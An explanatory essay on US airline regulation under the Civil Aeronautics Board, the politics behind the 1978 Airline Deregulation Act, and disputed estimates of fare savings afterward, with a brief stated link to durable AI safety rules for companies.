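# Airline deregulation as a reform that built its own defenders, and what it suggests for AI safety rules

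## What did airline regulation do before 1978, and who normally defends a policy?

From 1938 to 1978, the United States government decided which airlines could fly which routes and how much they could charge. Deregulation ended that control. President Jimmy Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, and the agency in charge, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), lost its powers in stages and closed at the start of 1985. Safety rules, which the Federal Aviation Administration handled, stayed in force. Most airlines and their unions had opposed the change, yet Congress has never brought the old controls back. A common explanation is that deregulation changed the industry so that new firms came to depend on open competition and the old ones no longer agreed on what they wanted from government. If that is right, it is relevant to other policies whose supporters worry about repeal,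 including safety rules for companies that build advanced AI. Judging this explanation requires knowing what the CAB did and why an economist in the early 1970s would have expected its rules to last.

### Who could fly where

Airlines in the early 1930s were numerous, small and short of money, and many relied on government payments for carrying mail. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) describes the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 as a success for the industry, which wanted protection from what people then called "destructive competition".

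Under the Act, no airline could operate without a certificate from the regulator (at first the Civil Aeronautics Authority, then the CAB from 1940). An airline that had flown continuously since mid-May 1938 could get a certificate for its existing routes largely by proving that it had done so. Every other applicant had to show that it was "fit, willing, and able" to run the service and that the service was "required by the public convenience and necessity". Otherwise, the regulator had to refuse. Any interested person could file a protest, most obviously the airline already flying the route. The certificate listed the cities an airline could serve, so adding one required a new proceeding. Dropping one also required permission.

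"Public convenience and necessity" was a vague standard, and the CAB interpreted it in favour of existing airlines. According to Borenstein and Rose, a large airline that wanted to enter a route had to show that it would not harm the airline already serving it. This was a strange requirement, since a new competitor usually takes passengers from the incumbent. The Board applied the same test to air freight. Elizabeth Bailey, an economist who sat on the Board in its last years, recounts in *Air Transportation Deregulation* that in 1975 it turned down a request from Federal Express, then limited to very small jets, to fly five larger aircraft. The company continued to send several small planes on its busier routes when one large plane would have been enough.

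The sixteen airlines that got their main routes in this way and kept flying became known as the trunk carriers. During and just after the Second World War, the CAB gave in to pressure from smaller towns and licensed a second group, the local service carriers, to connect those towns to the main network. It mostly kept them off the trunks' routes until the mid-1960s, when the subsidies they needed had become a political embarrassment and it let them into some busier markets. In 1978 the local service carriers still carried less than a tenth of domestic traffic.

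Between 1938 and 1976 the CAB certified no new trunk carriers, though Bailey reports that it turned away scores of applications from would-be airlines. Over roughly the same period, passenger traffic grew by 14 to 16 percent a year, which compounds to more than a hundredfold, while mergers reduced the number of trunk carriers from sixteen to eleven. There was little competition on individual routes either. Borenstein and Rose cite figures showing that, of the hundred largest city pairs in 1958, 23 had one airline with at least 90 percent of the traffic, and another 57 had two airlines that together had that much. The Board was strictest near the end of regulation. Alfred Kahn, the economist who became its chairman in 1977, notes in *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?* that for almost six years, until the mid-1970s, it refused as a matter of policy to hear any application for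 a change of routes.

### Fixed fares and empty seats

The CAB could set a minimum fare, a maximum fare or the exact fare. For three decades it did so without any formal standard, approving general increases when the airlines asked for them and usually refusing discounts. After an inquiry that ran from 1970 to 1974, it adopted a formula that based fares on distance. The formula used rough industry-wide costs, a 12 percent rate of return and an assumed load factor (the share of seats filled) of 55 percent. It made no allowance for differences between airlines. The CAB had also been unwilling to let an airline with older, slower aircraft charge less than a rival with new ones.

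The Civil Aeronautics Act left one large gap in this control by not letting the regulator restrict an airline's schedules or equipment. Airlines could not compete on price, so they competed on meals, legroom, new aircraft and, above all, the number of flights. With fares equal, travellers picked the most convenient departure, and the airline with most of the flights on a route tended to get an even larger share of the passengers.

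An invented example shows where this leads. Suppose several airlines share a route that 1,000 people fly each day at a fixed fare of $60, and each flight of a 100-seat aircraft costs $3,000. Ten full flights would carry everyone and earn the airlines $30,000 a day between them. But an airline that adds an eleventh flight fills it mostly with people who would have flown with somebody else, so it gains, and the others add flights to win them back. If the race runs its full course it ends at 20 flights a day, when each plane carries 50 passengers, takes in $3,000 and earns nothing. Now suppose the Board raises the fare to $75 to help the airlines out. A flight breaks even with 40 passengers, and the race runs on to 25 flights, with emptier planes and still no profit. (This ignores the travellers whom the higher fare would put off, which would make matters worse.)

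The CAB raised fares to restore profits, and the airlines responded by adding flights, which lowered load factors. Observers called this the "ratchet effect". By the early 1970s, Borenstein and Rose report, the average load factor had dropped below 50 percent. Economists later drew on the contrast with routes inside California, where the CAB had no authority and airlines competed on price. The average load factor there had been above 71 percent in the early 1960s.

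So high fares did not make the trunk airlines rich. By Kahn's figure, they earned an average of 3 percent on equity in the first half of the 1970s, against the 12 percent the Board had in mind. Much of the extra money travellers paid went into flying empty seats.

Other groups benefited from the system. The Act protected pilots by tying their pay and hours to a 1934 labour board decision, and later estimates collected by Borenstein and Rose suggest that regulation raised airline wages by a modest 10 to 15 percent. Small towns had flights that the market might not have supplied, because the CAB rewarded airlines for serving unprofitable routes by giving them profitable new ones. Airport operators borrowed against long leases with certificated airlines. Bailey found the same groups worried about reform or opposed to it in the 1970s: the major airlines and their unionised employees first, then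 smaller communities with subsidised service, then the airports.

### Why the rules should have lasted

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that, as a rule, an industry seeks out its own regulation and gets most of the benefit. An industry with political influence could ask for cash, and the airlines had received $1.5 billion in mail subsidies through 1968. But cash attracts newcomers, who take a share of it. Stigler reasoned that control over entry is worth more because it keeps them out, and the CAB's record on new trunk carriers was one of his leading examples. People usually call this "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase doesn't appear in the article.

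Voters had little reason to fight airline regulation, because each traveller lost only a little from it while each airline gained a lot. Suppose that regulation costs 10 million travellers $20 a year each and brings ten airlines $20 million a year each, so that both totals are $200 million. (In reality the travellers lose more than the airlines gain, because of the empty seats.) A traveller who spent an afternoon finding out how the CAB set fares and then wrote to a senator would use up more than $20 worth of time for a tiny chance of changing anything. An airline could spend $1 million on lawyers and lobbyists and still be $19 million ahead. Ten airlines can also organize more easily than 10 million travellers. To match a joint lobbying fund of $10 million, the travellers would have to contribute a dollar each, and every one of them would do better to let the others pay. Economists call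 the airlines' interest concentrated and the travellers' interest diffuse, and predict that the concentrated interest normally wins.

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the argument into algebra. A regulator wants the largest possible majority, M:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of voters, n is the number in the favoured group, f is the probability that a member of that group supports the regulator, and h is the probability that somebody outside it opposes. Support depends on the net gain per member, g:

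g = (T − K − C(n)) / n

T is the total transfer to the group, K is what the group spends on quieting the opposition, and C(n) is the cost of organising n people. A larger group has more votes, but each member gets less and is less likely to bother voting, so the winning group tends to be small.

The algebra also led Peltzman to amend Stigler's theory. Each extra dollar taken from the losers provokes more opposition, so a regulator who wants to stay in office lets the industry extract less than the maximum. The regulator can also gain by turning some of the losers into winners with a subsidised price. This fits the CAB fairly well. In this theory customers lose from regulation, but small-town customers who got cheap flights had good reason to like it.

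The Stigler and Peltzman papers make up what economists call the economic theory of regulation, in which governments supply regulation to well-organised groups at the expense of the unorganised public. By that theory the CAB looked safe, but two years after Peltzman's paper, Congress voted to abolish the agency. Michael Levine, a lawyer and economist, had worked on the reform as a senior CAB staff member. In *Revisionism Revised?* (1981), he listed airlines among several industries that the government deregulated at about this time, and concluded that the theory neither predicted nor explained these events very well.

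The 3 percent return partly resolves the puzzle. By 1975 the trunk airlines had less to defend than my invented figure of $20 million each suggests, and Peltzman himself argued in 1989, as Borenstein and Rose report, that changing economic interests had helped bring about deregulation. But most of the airlines still fought the bill, which suggests they thought they had something to lose.

### How a policy makes its own defenders

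Stigler's theory makes the reform's survival seem even odder than its passage. After 1978, the travellers who gained were still scattered and the airlines that had lost their protection were still few, rich and organised, so by his reasoning the airlines should have won it back.

One way out is to stop assuming that the groups stay the same. Policy feedback occurs when an enacted policy changes the interests and strength of groups, and so changes later politics. The political scientist Paul Pierson surveyed the idea in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), writing that "if interest groups shape policies, policies also shape interest groups."

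Pierson describes more than one way this can happen. A policy can provide benefits that give people a reason to organise. After Congress first made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans formed a lobby and demanded more. A policy can also lead people to make commitments that are hard to undo. American workers pay for the pensions of current retirees, so a switch to private saving would leave one generation paying twice, for its parents and for itself. Pierson partly blames this problem for Ronald Reagan's failure to restructure public pensions. Margaret Thatcher managed a large shift towards private pensions in Britain, where the comparable state scheme had not had time to mature.

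Policy feedback can also create opponents. In the early 1970s Congress passed regulatory laws that applied across many industries, and executives who previously had little in common formed or revived organisations to fight the laws.

The CAB's history fits the pattern. Airports signed leases, pilots negotiated contracts and towns got used to their flights, all assuming that the certificates would stay. By the 1970s they were defending a law that few of them had asked for in 1938.

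To create defenders, a reform has to give a small group of firms a large stake in keeping it. In the earlier example, ten airlines would each gain $20 million a year from getting the old rules back. Suppose five new airlines each earn $30 million a year on routes the old rules would have closed to them. These are dependent firms, meaning firms that would lose much of their business if the government repealed the policy. They would join travellers with $20 at stake in opposing a bill to restore the rules. Each has more to lose than any of the old airlines has to gain, and the five are also few enough to organize easily. Some of the old airlines may also have bought aircraft and rearranged their routes to suit open competition, which would give them commitments of their own to protect.

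That is how the mechanism would work, but it is harder to establish whether it did. Pierson acknowledged that his examples were illustrations and that nobody knew how common such effects were. He also noted that when a policy locks itself in, there is usually no conflict over it, because people stop proposing the alternative. But conflict would also be absent if few people had wanted the alternative in the first place. Levine suggested reviving, in modified form, the older view that governments mostly try to regulate in the public interest, get misled, and tend to correct the mistake once it becomes public. On that view, deregulation could have lasted because people thought it worked, with no help from firms that depended on it. The main way to tell the two explanations apart is to see who opposes an attempt to bring regulation back.

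## How did economists and a few officials get airlines deregulated?

Economists criticised the CAB's control of entry for 25 years before Congress took much notice. Lucile Keyes argued in 1949 that the government was wrong to keep new airlines out of the passenger business. In 1962 Richard Caves of Harvard examined the usual justification, that airlines resembled railways and competition would only duplicate expensive facilities. He found no sign that a larger airline network had lower costs, so there was no natural monopoly (a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several) for the CAB to regulate. The costly fixed parts of air travel are the airports and the airspace, which governments control, and an aircraft that loses money on one route can fly another. Caves called for "relatively free competition", according to a history of the reform from Stanford's Hoover Institution.

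To learn what free competition would do, economists studied markets the CAB did not regulate. In 1965 Levine showed that fares within California were about half those on routes of similar length that crossed state lines. William Jordan reached a similar result in 1970. Bailey adds that the California airlines were generally profitable, so their low fares were sustainable. Bailey also notes that traffic between Los Angeles and San Francisco, which people had considered a fully developed market, grew much faster once the low-fare airlines arrived than traffic on similar routes under the CAB, so regulated fares were evidently keeping many people from flying.

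In 1974 George Douglas and James Miller modelled the race to add flights and found that it left planes emptiest on long routes. New aircraft had made long flights cheaper relative to short ones, but the CAB's fare formula had not kept up, so the gap between fare and cost was widest on long routes, and airlines competed it away by flying emptier planes. An efficient system would have fuller planes on long routes than on short ones. Somebody with a morning meeting in San Francisco cares a great deal whether the plane from Los Angeles leaves at 7:30 or 10:00. On a flight to New York the difference matters less, and most passengers would accept fewer departures and a fuller plane in return for a lower fare.

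### Kennedy's hearings

In 1974 Senator Edward Kennedy learned that he would chair a minor subcommittee on administrative procedure. He hired Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, to run its staff. Breyer offered him two subjects, airline regulation or the procedural reforms that Watergate had suggested, and Kennedy chose airlines. A different committee handled aviation law, and the chairman of its aviation subcommittee, Senator Howard Cannon of Nevada, was suspicious of deregulation.

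The hearings began in February 1975. John Barnum, then acting Secretary of Transportation, was the first executive branch witness to support deregulation, and he describes the day in FindLaw's *What Prompted Airline Deregulation 20 Years Ago?* (1998). President Gerald Ford had to approve his appearance personally, because Ford worried about offending Cannon, an old friend. Barnum and Breyer had written both the questions and the answers the night before. When Kennedy started to quibble with one answer, Breyer poked him in the ribs and told him in a loud whisper that the answer was right and to ask the next question.

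So the inquiry was less open than it looked. But its main evidence was a comparison of two routes, and the airlines had every chance to challenge it. Bailey gives the 1974 figures. Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA) flew only within California.

| | San Francisco–Los Angeles, PSA | Boston–Washington, CAB-regulated |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 338 miles | 399 miles |
| Fare | $18.75 | $41.67 |
| Fare per mile | 5.5 cents | 10.4 cents |
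| Passengers on the route | about 915,000 | about 981,000 |
| Seats on a Boeing 727-200 | 158 | 121 (American Airlines) |
| Average share of seats filled | 60 percent | 55 percent (American Airlines) |

Breyer's staff checked each possible excuse for the price difference. Distance explained little, since the eastern trip was only 18 percent longer but cost 122 percent more. Traffic was about the same on both routes. Boston has worse winters, but Federal Aviation Administration data showed that weather added no cost. The staff also asked the Air Transport Association, the trunk airlines' trade body, to do its own study of the differences between regulated and unregulated fares. That study could account for only about $6 of a gap that was $20 to $30 on most routes.

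PSA fitted more seats and filled more of them, so on these averages it carried about 95 people on a 727 and American about 67. At PSA's rate per mile, the trip from Boston to Washington would have cost about $22. Collecting the same revenue from 67 passengers instead of 95 raises the fare to about $31.50. Emptier planes with fewer seats explain roughly half of the difference, and the other $10 or so went to higher wages, idle aircraft and whatever else regulated airlines had let their fares cover. The half due to seating and load is hardly a defence of the CAB either, because an airline that cannot cut its fares has little reason to fit more seats or work hard to fill them.

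*Airline Deregulation* (Ascik, 1978), a briefing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, records a better reply from the airlines, that success within one state would not carry over to the whole country. PSA flew short, busy routes with quick turnarounds. Its crews rarely had to stay overnight, and it had no duty to serve small towns. These differences don't justify the fare between Boston and Washington, which was also a short, busy route. The argument is stronger for a flight between two small cities in Montana, and the hearings could not settle what would happen there.

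The trade association forecast to Kennedy that his proposals would eliminate 272 nonstop trunk routes and 826 subsidised regional ones, and would raise federal subsidies from $70 million a year to more than $1 billion. The association had little credibility by then. In 1974 its president had told Congress that a bill to allow cheaper charter tours would be "the beginning of the end" of the national air system. The CAB later allowed the tours, and by 1976 Cannon was remarking that United was the airline gaining most from them. Still, enough members of Congress worried about small towns that every serious bill from then on included a subsidy for those towns.

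The hearings also coincided with a scandal. *The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation* (Schiller, 2020) cites newspaper stories from March 1975 about the suicide of the CAB's enforcement chief. A note accused the agency's chairman of cutting off inquiries into political gifts from airlines, but CAB officials disagreed about the accusation. Breyer had worried that the subject was too dull for the press, but it was on the front page for a few weeks.

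He had also told Kennedy that the effort was worthwhile because looser rules would lower fares at a time of high inflation, according to a book quoted in Portside's *The Surprising Collection of Politicos Who Brought Us Destructive Airline Deregulation*.

### Reformers inside the government

The Ford administration was already drafting its own bill. Barnum had come to the subject through his work in 1974 helping to combine six bankrupt railways in the Northeast into a single company, Conrail. He blamed their failure largely on regulation that had left them with too much track and too little traffic. Congress was about to spend billions of dollars on Conrail, and its transport specialists did not want to rescue the airlines next.

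Ford's bill reached the Senate in October 1975. According to Ascik's summary, it would have let airlines raise fares by 10 percent a year without the CAB's permission. They could have cut fares by 20 percent in the first year and 40 percent in the second, and after that by any amount that still covered operating costs. MacAvoy (1975), a member of Ford's Council of Economic Advisers, reported in a memo that the plan had led the evening news on two of the three networks and won support from newspapers as different as the *New York Times* and the *Dallas Morning News*.

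Some of the CAB's own staff had lost faith too. According to the Hoover Institution's history, Michael Roach, a young lawyer at the agency, had to write up the Board's reasons for giving a route to a particular airline. His superiors told him only which airline had won, so he made up the reasons, and the Board did not change a word. Roach left in 1974 convinced that the system was indefensible, and returned three years later to help dismantle it.

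In 1975 the CAB asked another insider, Roy Pulsifer, to study its performance. He picked three colleagues and Lucile Keyes, who had made the case against entry controls 26 years earlier. In July they recommended ending controls on entry, exit and fares within three to five years. Noll and Owen, in *What Makes Reform Happen?* (1983), call the report a blueprint for turning the CAB around, and cite it as evidence that the agency had begun to change well before its famous reformers arrived in 1977. John Robson, a Ford appointee who chaired the CAB from 1975 to 1977, later explained that no agency was going to have money for new programmes, while airline deregulation was already under discussion and offered a rare chance to change something.

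### A trial run with freight

In June 1976 Robson's CAB proposed that Congress deal with air freight separately and deregulate it almost completely, which went further than either Ford or Kennedy had suggested for the whole industry. Federal Express stood to gain because the Board had refused to let it fly larger planes. Its founder, Fred Smith, took the complaint to Congress with a postcard campaign.

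Flying Tiger, the largest all-cargo airline, needed more persuading. Barnum met two of its executives in a Washington hotel the night before a House hearing but failed to convince them that deregulation would help them, so he had to hedge his testimony the next day. By 1977 the company supported deregulation, and its lawyers were working on the bill with Federal Express's. Passenger airlines also carried freight and might have objected, but they were busy fighting over the passenger bill and said nothing. When that bill stalled, Cannon introduced an amendment to deregulate only the cargo airlines, and Carter signed it on 9 November 1977.

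Cargo airlines could now fly larger aircraft wherever they liked within the country and set their own prices. Bailey reports that Flying Tiger's shares rose 47 percent between October and December 1977, while an index of transport companies rose 5.5 percent. Federal Express began buying jets seven times the size of its largest planes, and its shipments grew 38 percent in 1978, up from 15 percent the year before. Cities that had lost freight services gained the most new ones.

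Bailey thinks this made the passenger bill much easier to pass. It probably calmed fears of immediate chaos. But the Senate voted on the passenger bill only five months after the freight law took effect, and the experience of a few cargo airlines could not show whether small towns would keep their passenger flights.

### Kahn loosens the rules

Alfred Kahn took over the CAB in the summer of 1977. He had written the leading textbook on the economics of regulation, but according to the Hoover Institution, he decided to deregulate only after reading the research and seeing the agency at work. Bailey joined him on the Board, and Levine and another academic economist, Darius Gaskins, took senior staff jobs.

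Their main device was the "show cause" order, which reversed the burden of proof. Kahn's team announced what it intended to allow and asked the airlines to show why it should not. In one order, the Board proposed to let airlines sell up to 35 percent of their tickets at a discount, to fill seats at quiet times. In another, it proposed to let any airline fly any route to or from airports such as Newark, Baltimore, Chicago Midway and San Jose, which had few flights for the size of their cities.

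The team chose the order of these changes with Congress in mind. It let airlines cut fares before letting them raise fares, and it opened airports in cities that wanted more flights. Travellers would benefit early, and airlines with empty seats would also benefit, at least for a while. In his *Airline Deregulation Legislation Statement by the President* of April 1978, Carter said that many airlines had already begun to lower fares in expectation of the law.

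Senator Spark Matsunaga of Hawaii argued roughly, in June 1977, that Congress might not need to pass a new statute because the CAB could do all this under the existing one. His speech, *Airline Reform* (1977), was subtitled "Improvements Possible Within Our Present Regulatory Structure". Barnum considered the argument a diversion, because the statute and past court rulings limited what any chairman could do. A later chairman could also issue the opposite orders.

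### Airlines break ranks

Nearly all the airlines fought the bill at first. Barnum names American, Allegheny, Eastern, TWA and Delta among the strongest opponents. They were used to a system that let them raise fares to cover pay rises for pilots. They also borrowed against their route certificates, which would be worth little once anybody could fly the routes. For the same reason, Ascik reports, most of the institutions that lent to airlines opposed reform. Airports, small towns and unions also had benefits to protect, and the unions most feared non-union airlines. All these opponents also said safety would suffer. Barnum admits he found this hard to answer, since nobody could prove in advance that an airline under pressure to save money would not skimp on maintenance.

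The airlines that changed sides had particular reasons for doing so:

- United was the largest airline, with about a fifth of the market, and complained that the CAB had given it almost no new routes in eight years. The Hoover Institution's history dates its endorsement of deregulation to 1975. Barnum remembers its head, Richard Ferris, only as "eventually less adamant".
- Continental resented a proposal that would have protected United's routes to Hawaii from competition.
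- Pan Am flew mainly abroad and wanted domestic routes.
- Northwest could cover its costs with 43 percent of its seats filled, while United needed 59 percent, so it expected to manage under either system.

This split hurt the unions, perhaps more than they realised. The pilots' association had no full-time lobbyists, and the economist Gary McDonnell guesses that the unions were relying on the airlines to lobby for them.

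Supporters were meanwhile becoming better organised. A White House memo for the signing ceremony, which the Eno Center for Transportation (2023) republished, lists representatives of United, Western, PSA and Hughes Air West. It also lists the National Association of Manufacturers, two groups linked to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, an association of freight shippers and the director of an "Ad Hoc Committee for Airline Deregulation". An invitation is weak evidence of how hard anyone had lobbied, but it does show that by October 1978 some large airlines were content to be seen at the ceremony.

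### What the Act changed

The Senate Commerce Committee approved a passenger bill by 11 votes to 2 in October 1977, after eighteen drafting sessions. The Senate passed its bill by 83 to 9 in April 1978, and the House passed its version by 363 to 8 in September. The two chambers agreed on a final text on 14 October, the Senate by 82 to 4 and the House by 356 to 6. Carter signed it on 24 October (Bailey's paper gives the 28th).

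The U.S. *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* opened the industry in stages. An applicant for a route no longer had to prove that the public required the service. The service only had to be "consistent with" public convenience and necessity, and anyone who disagreed had to prove that it was not. If an airline was not using its rights to a route and few others were flying the route, the Board generally had to give it to the first qualified airline that asked.

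A programme of automatic entry also let each airline pick one new route a year in 1979, 1980 and 1981 and start flying it without any test of public need. An airline could protect one of its own routes each year by filing a notice in early January. An airline with 100 routes and 20 rivals could therefore protect one route, but the rivals could choose among the other 99, and in principle it could face 20 new competitors by the summer.

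The Act set expiry dates for the remaining controls. The public-need test for domestic routes would end on 31 December 1981 and control of domestic fares on 1 January 1983. The CAB would close on 1 January 1985, and its leftover duties would go mostly to the Departments of Transportation and Justice. It had to send Congress a review by the start of 1984, including its opinion on whether the public interest required it to continue. This gave opponents one scheduled opportunity to argue for keeping the agency. The Act also barred states from regulating the fares, routes or services of interstate airlines, so states could not rebuild the old system locally.

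The Act guaranteed air service to small communities. According to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*, the guarantee lasted ten years and covered every city listed on an airline's certificate when the Act passed. The Board had to decide what level of service was essential for each place. An airline that wanted to go below that level had to give notice, usually ninety days, and the Board would look for a replacement, subsidizing it if necessary. If the Board found no replacement, it could make the airline stay for thirty days at a time while covering the airline's losses. Levine points out that this was very different from the old practice of supporting little-used routes with profits from busy ones. Taxpayers could now see what each service cost, which made it harder to provide too much.

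Airline workers who lost jobs or pay because of the Act could claim monthly payments, moving expenses and compensation for selling a house at a loss, but only if Congress funded these benefits in later budgets. The Act made a firmer promise that anyone laid off in the next ten years would be first in line for jobs at other established airlines. Unions benefited immediately, because the Act cancelled the mutual aid agreements through which airlines had insured one another against strikes and put tight limits on new ones.

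In some respects the bill got stronger on its way to becoming law, although bills often get weaker as the affected industry wins exceptions. The committee's version, as Ascik described it in January 1978, still required the applicant to prove that a new route was in the public interest, and would have let each airline shield twelve routes over five years. The Act moved the burden of proof to opponents and let each airline shield only three routes over three years. Kahn's discounts and the first results from freight came in between and may have helped, although the timing alone does not prove it.

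### Why the bill passed

The best-known explanation comes from *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), by the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Remembering Martha Derthick & The Politics of Ideas*, they were struck that some of the country's most powerful industries had joined organised labour, fought as hard as they could, and lost. Their explanation was that "elite opinion converged in support of reform". Economists had agreed on a diagnosis years before, so when politicians wanted to act on rising prices, a worked-out proposal was already available.

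The order of events mostly supports this. Kennedy, Ford's officials and the CAB's own staff took up the cause in 1974 and 1975. Apart from United, the airlines that defected seem to have done so later, and Barnum says they came round more slowly than Congress did. The strongest example is Cannon, who chaired the committee that could have blocked the bill, but went from sceptic to steering it through. Levine thinks the results from California and Texas were probably indispensable in winning over people like Cannon, who were reluctant to tamper with a system that seemed to work.

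McDonnell, in *What caused airline deregulation*, accepts that the economists mattered but denies that ideas were enough. He relies on a model by the political scientist Barry Weingast, in which members of Congress do not supervise an agency closely and judge it by whether their constituents complain. This can let an agency serve an industry for decades. In the early 1970s, fuel prices, recession and competition in service pushed airline profits down, and busy routes no longer earned enough to support thin ones. The CAB responded by protecting the airlines more openly. It approved agrements between competitors to limit the number of seats they offered, and by 1975, Barnum says, these covered 29 percent of the three largest airlines' traffic. It even regulated, in Noll and Owen's words, "the amount of meat that could lawfully be served on a sandwich". All this made the CAB an attractive target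 for an ambitious senator, and with returns so low the airlines had less to defend.

The freight law provides a rough test, since the same economists, agency and Congress were involved in both reforms. It took about seventeen months from the CAB's proposal to Carter's signature and gave cargo airlines nearly complete freedom. The passenger bill took three years from Ford's first draft and came with a long transition, subsidies and job protection. The main difference was that the cargo airlines wanted reform and most of the passenger airlines did not. This favours McDonnell's explanation, which combines ideas and interests, although freight was also a smaller and less visible issue.

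Inflation explains when Congress deregulated airlines better than why it chose deregulation. In his *Statement on House of Representatives Action Approving the Legislation*, Carter promised that the bill "will cut inflation". But Congress's auditors had estimated in 1977 that lighter regulation could save travellers $1.4 billion a year, a large sum for travellers but well under 1 percent of American consumer spending. Inflation made any promise of lower prices attractive. It could equally have led Congress to demand tighter control of fares, and might have done so without the economists' work.

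Schiller traces the reform's origins to the left. He argues that historians have paid too much attention to free-market conservatives and too little to the distrust of bureaucracy in the New Left and the counterculture of the 1960s. Some of his evidence comes from the reformers' own footnotes. Kahn's textbook cites Gabriel Kolko, a left-wing historian who argued that big business had wanted regulation all along, and Charles Reich, whose bestseller *The Greening of America* attacked the administrative state. Breyer cited Kolko and Nader. In 1973 Nader's researchers had published a book on regulation and monopoly with a chapter on the CAB. Reason's *The Curious Politics of Deregulation* reports that in December 1975 Kennedy told an audience that the economy's problems had arisen "under the guidance of federal agencies", not from unbridled competition.

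Kahn's citation of Kolko doesn't show that Kolko changed his mind, and the California fares would have supported the same conclusion even without the counterculture's ideas. Schiller's argument is more useful for explaining the size of the majorities. Liberal Democrats could more comfortably vote against the airline unions' wishes if they saw the CAB as a tool of big business. Conservatives could vote for the same bill because it took decisions away from the government.

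The new airlines that later depended on open competition play almost no part in any of these accounts, because most of them did not exist yet. Levine observes that Congress gave up control of entry without any clear idea of which firms would benefit. The airlines didn't know much better. Barnum counts American and Allegheny, two of the loudest opponents of deregulation, among its biggest winners. Pan Am, which switched to supporting deregulation in the hope of gaining domestic routes, failed to develop them and later went out of business.

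## Who gained and who lost after 1978?

Air fares fell after deregulation, as the economists had promised. Fares are usually measured by yield, the average amount an airline collects for flying one passenger one mile. Borenstein and Rose calculate that inflation-adjusted domestic yields fell 2.0 percent a year between 1978 and 1988. Supporters often give the reform all the credit. ITIF, a technology think tank, refers in its *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation Regarding Competition in Air Transportation* (2025) to a "45-year decline that began with airline deregulation".

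The decline began earlier. In the ten years before the Act, real yields fell by 2.1 percent a year, which compounds to 19 percent over the decade, against 18 percent in the decade after it. Traffic also grew faster before 1978. Econlib's encyclopedia article on deregulation attributes the earlier fall largely to jets and jumbo jets. Dempsey (2008), in *The Financial Performance of the Airline Industry Post-Deregulation*, goes further and blames deregulation for slowing the fall, because it led airlines to route passengers through hubs with smaller planes. (Dempsey is a law professor who was also vice chairman of Frontier Airlines' parent company.)

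A comparison of fares before and after 1978 therefore cannot show whether deregulation lowered them. Regulated fares might have stopped falling anyway, because airlines could replace propeller planes with jets only once and fuel prices jumped soon after the Act passed. To measure the effect of deregulation, we would need to know how high fares would have been in, say, 2005 if the CAB had still been setting them.

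### What the CAB would have charged

Economists can estimate what passengers would have paid under regulation because the CAB's distance formula stayed in use after the CAB closed. The 1978 Act required the CAB to keep the formula up to date under the name Standard Industry Fare Level, and the Department of Transportation later took over the job. Each update adjusts the July 1979 formula's fares for changes in the industry's operating cost per seat-mile. The government also collects a 10 percent sample of all airline tickets, so researchers can compare what passengers paid for each sampled trip with what the formula would have charged.

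The best-known result is that fares in 2005 were about 30 percent below the formula, a gain to travellers of about $28 billion that year. Bailey took these numbers from a draft of Borenstein and Rose's chapter. The published version instead gives figures for 2011, when fares were 26 percent below the formula and travellers gained about $31 billion.

To turn a percentage into dollars, Borenstein and Rose assume a demand elasticity of −1, which means that travellers spend the same total amount whatever the fare. Suppose 1,000 people fly a route at $74 and the formula fare is $100. They spend $74,000, so at $100 only 740 people would have flown. Those 740 save $26 each, or $19,240. The other 260 were willing to pay something between $74 and $100, so they gain less, about $3,000 in total. The general formula is

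gain = total spending × ln(formula fare ÷ actual fare)

which here is $74,000 × 0.30, or about $22,000.

Borenstein and Rose are much less sure of their estimate than the people who quote it. The formula assumes that airlines fill 55 percent of their seats, but by 2011 they were filling 83 percent. Spreading the cost of a flight over the extra passengers would lower the formula fare by 27 percent and eliminate the whole gain. The formula was also meant for full-price coach tickets, but regulated airlines sold some cheaper ones. If average fares under regulation would have been 15 percent below the formula fare, about half of the gain would disappear.

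The second correction comes from *Did Passenger Fare Savings Occur After Airline Deregulation?* (Richards, 2007), which makes the strongest case that the savings are mostly an illusion. Richards points out that the CAB's formula set a ceiling for ordinary coach fares. In 1976, before Kahn arrived, passengers on full fares paid on average 84.5 percent of the formula rate, because the category included night flights and children's and military tickets. Later updates to the formula were also more generous than the CAB had been. Before 1978 the Board refused to count the cost of planes with too few seats or too few hours in the air. Based on its own adjusted accounts for 1977, it would have rejected any fare increase above about 1 percent, even though the airlines were earning 5.1 percent on their investment and the target was 12 percent.

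Richards therefore compares later fares with 1979 fares rather than with the formula. The table gives average fares as a percentage of the formula rate.

| Length of trip | 1979 | 1988 | 2000 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 250 miles | 98 | 136 | 140 | 133 |
| 501–750 miles | 97 | 117 | 106 | 95 |
| 1,001–1,500 miles | 85 | 84 | 85 | 67 |
| Over 2,000 miles | 73 | 61 | 79 | 54 |
| All trips | 86 | 86 | 90 | 73 |

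On this evidence, travellers as a whole had gained nothing by 1988 and had lost a little by 2000. The large savings appeared only after the attacks of September 2001, when demand collapsed and airlines cut fares below their costs. By Dempsey's figures, US airlines lost $35 billion from 2001 to 2006. Much of what travellers saved in 2005 came from the airlines' shareholders, lenders and employees, so an estimate for 2005 is a poor guide to the whole period.

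Richards is right about the ceiling, but his method can miss savings because the formula follows the industry's actual costs. If competition made airlines more efficient, the formula fare fell along with the real one. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston tried to correct for this in 1995 by raising the formula fare by 1.2 percent a year until 1983, 8.7 percent in all. They estimated that travellers saved $12 billion a year in 1993 dollars. Richards replies that costs fell in those years mainly because planes got bigger, with 21 percent more seats on average in 1983 than in 1976, and that this had little to do with deregulation.

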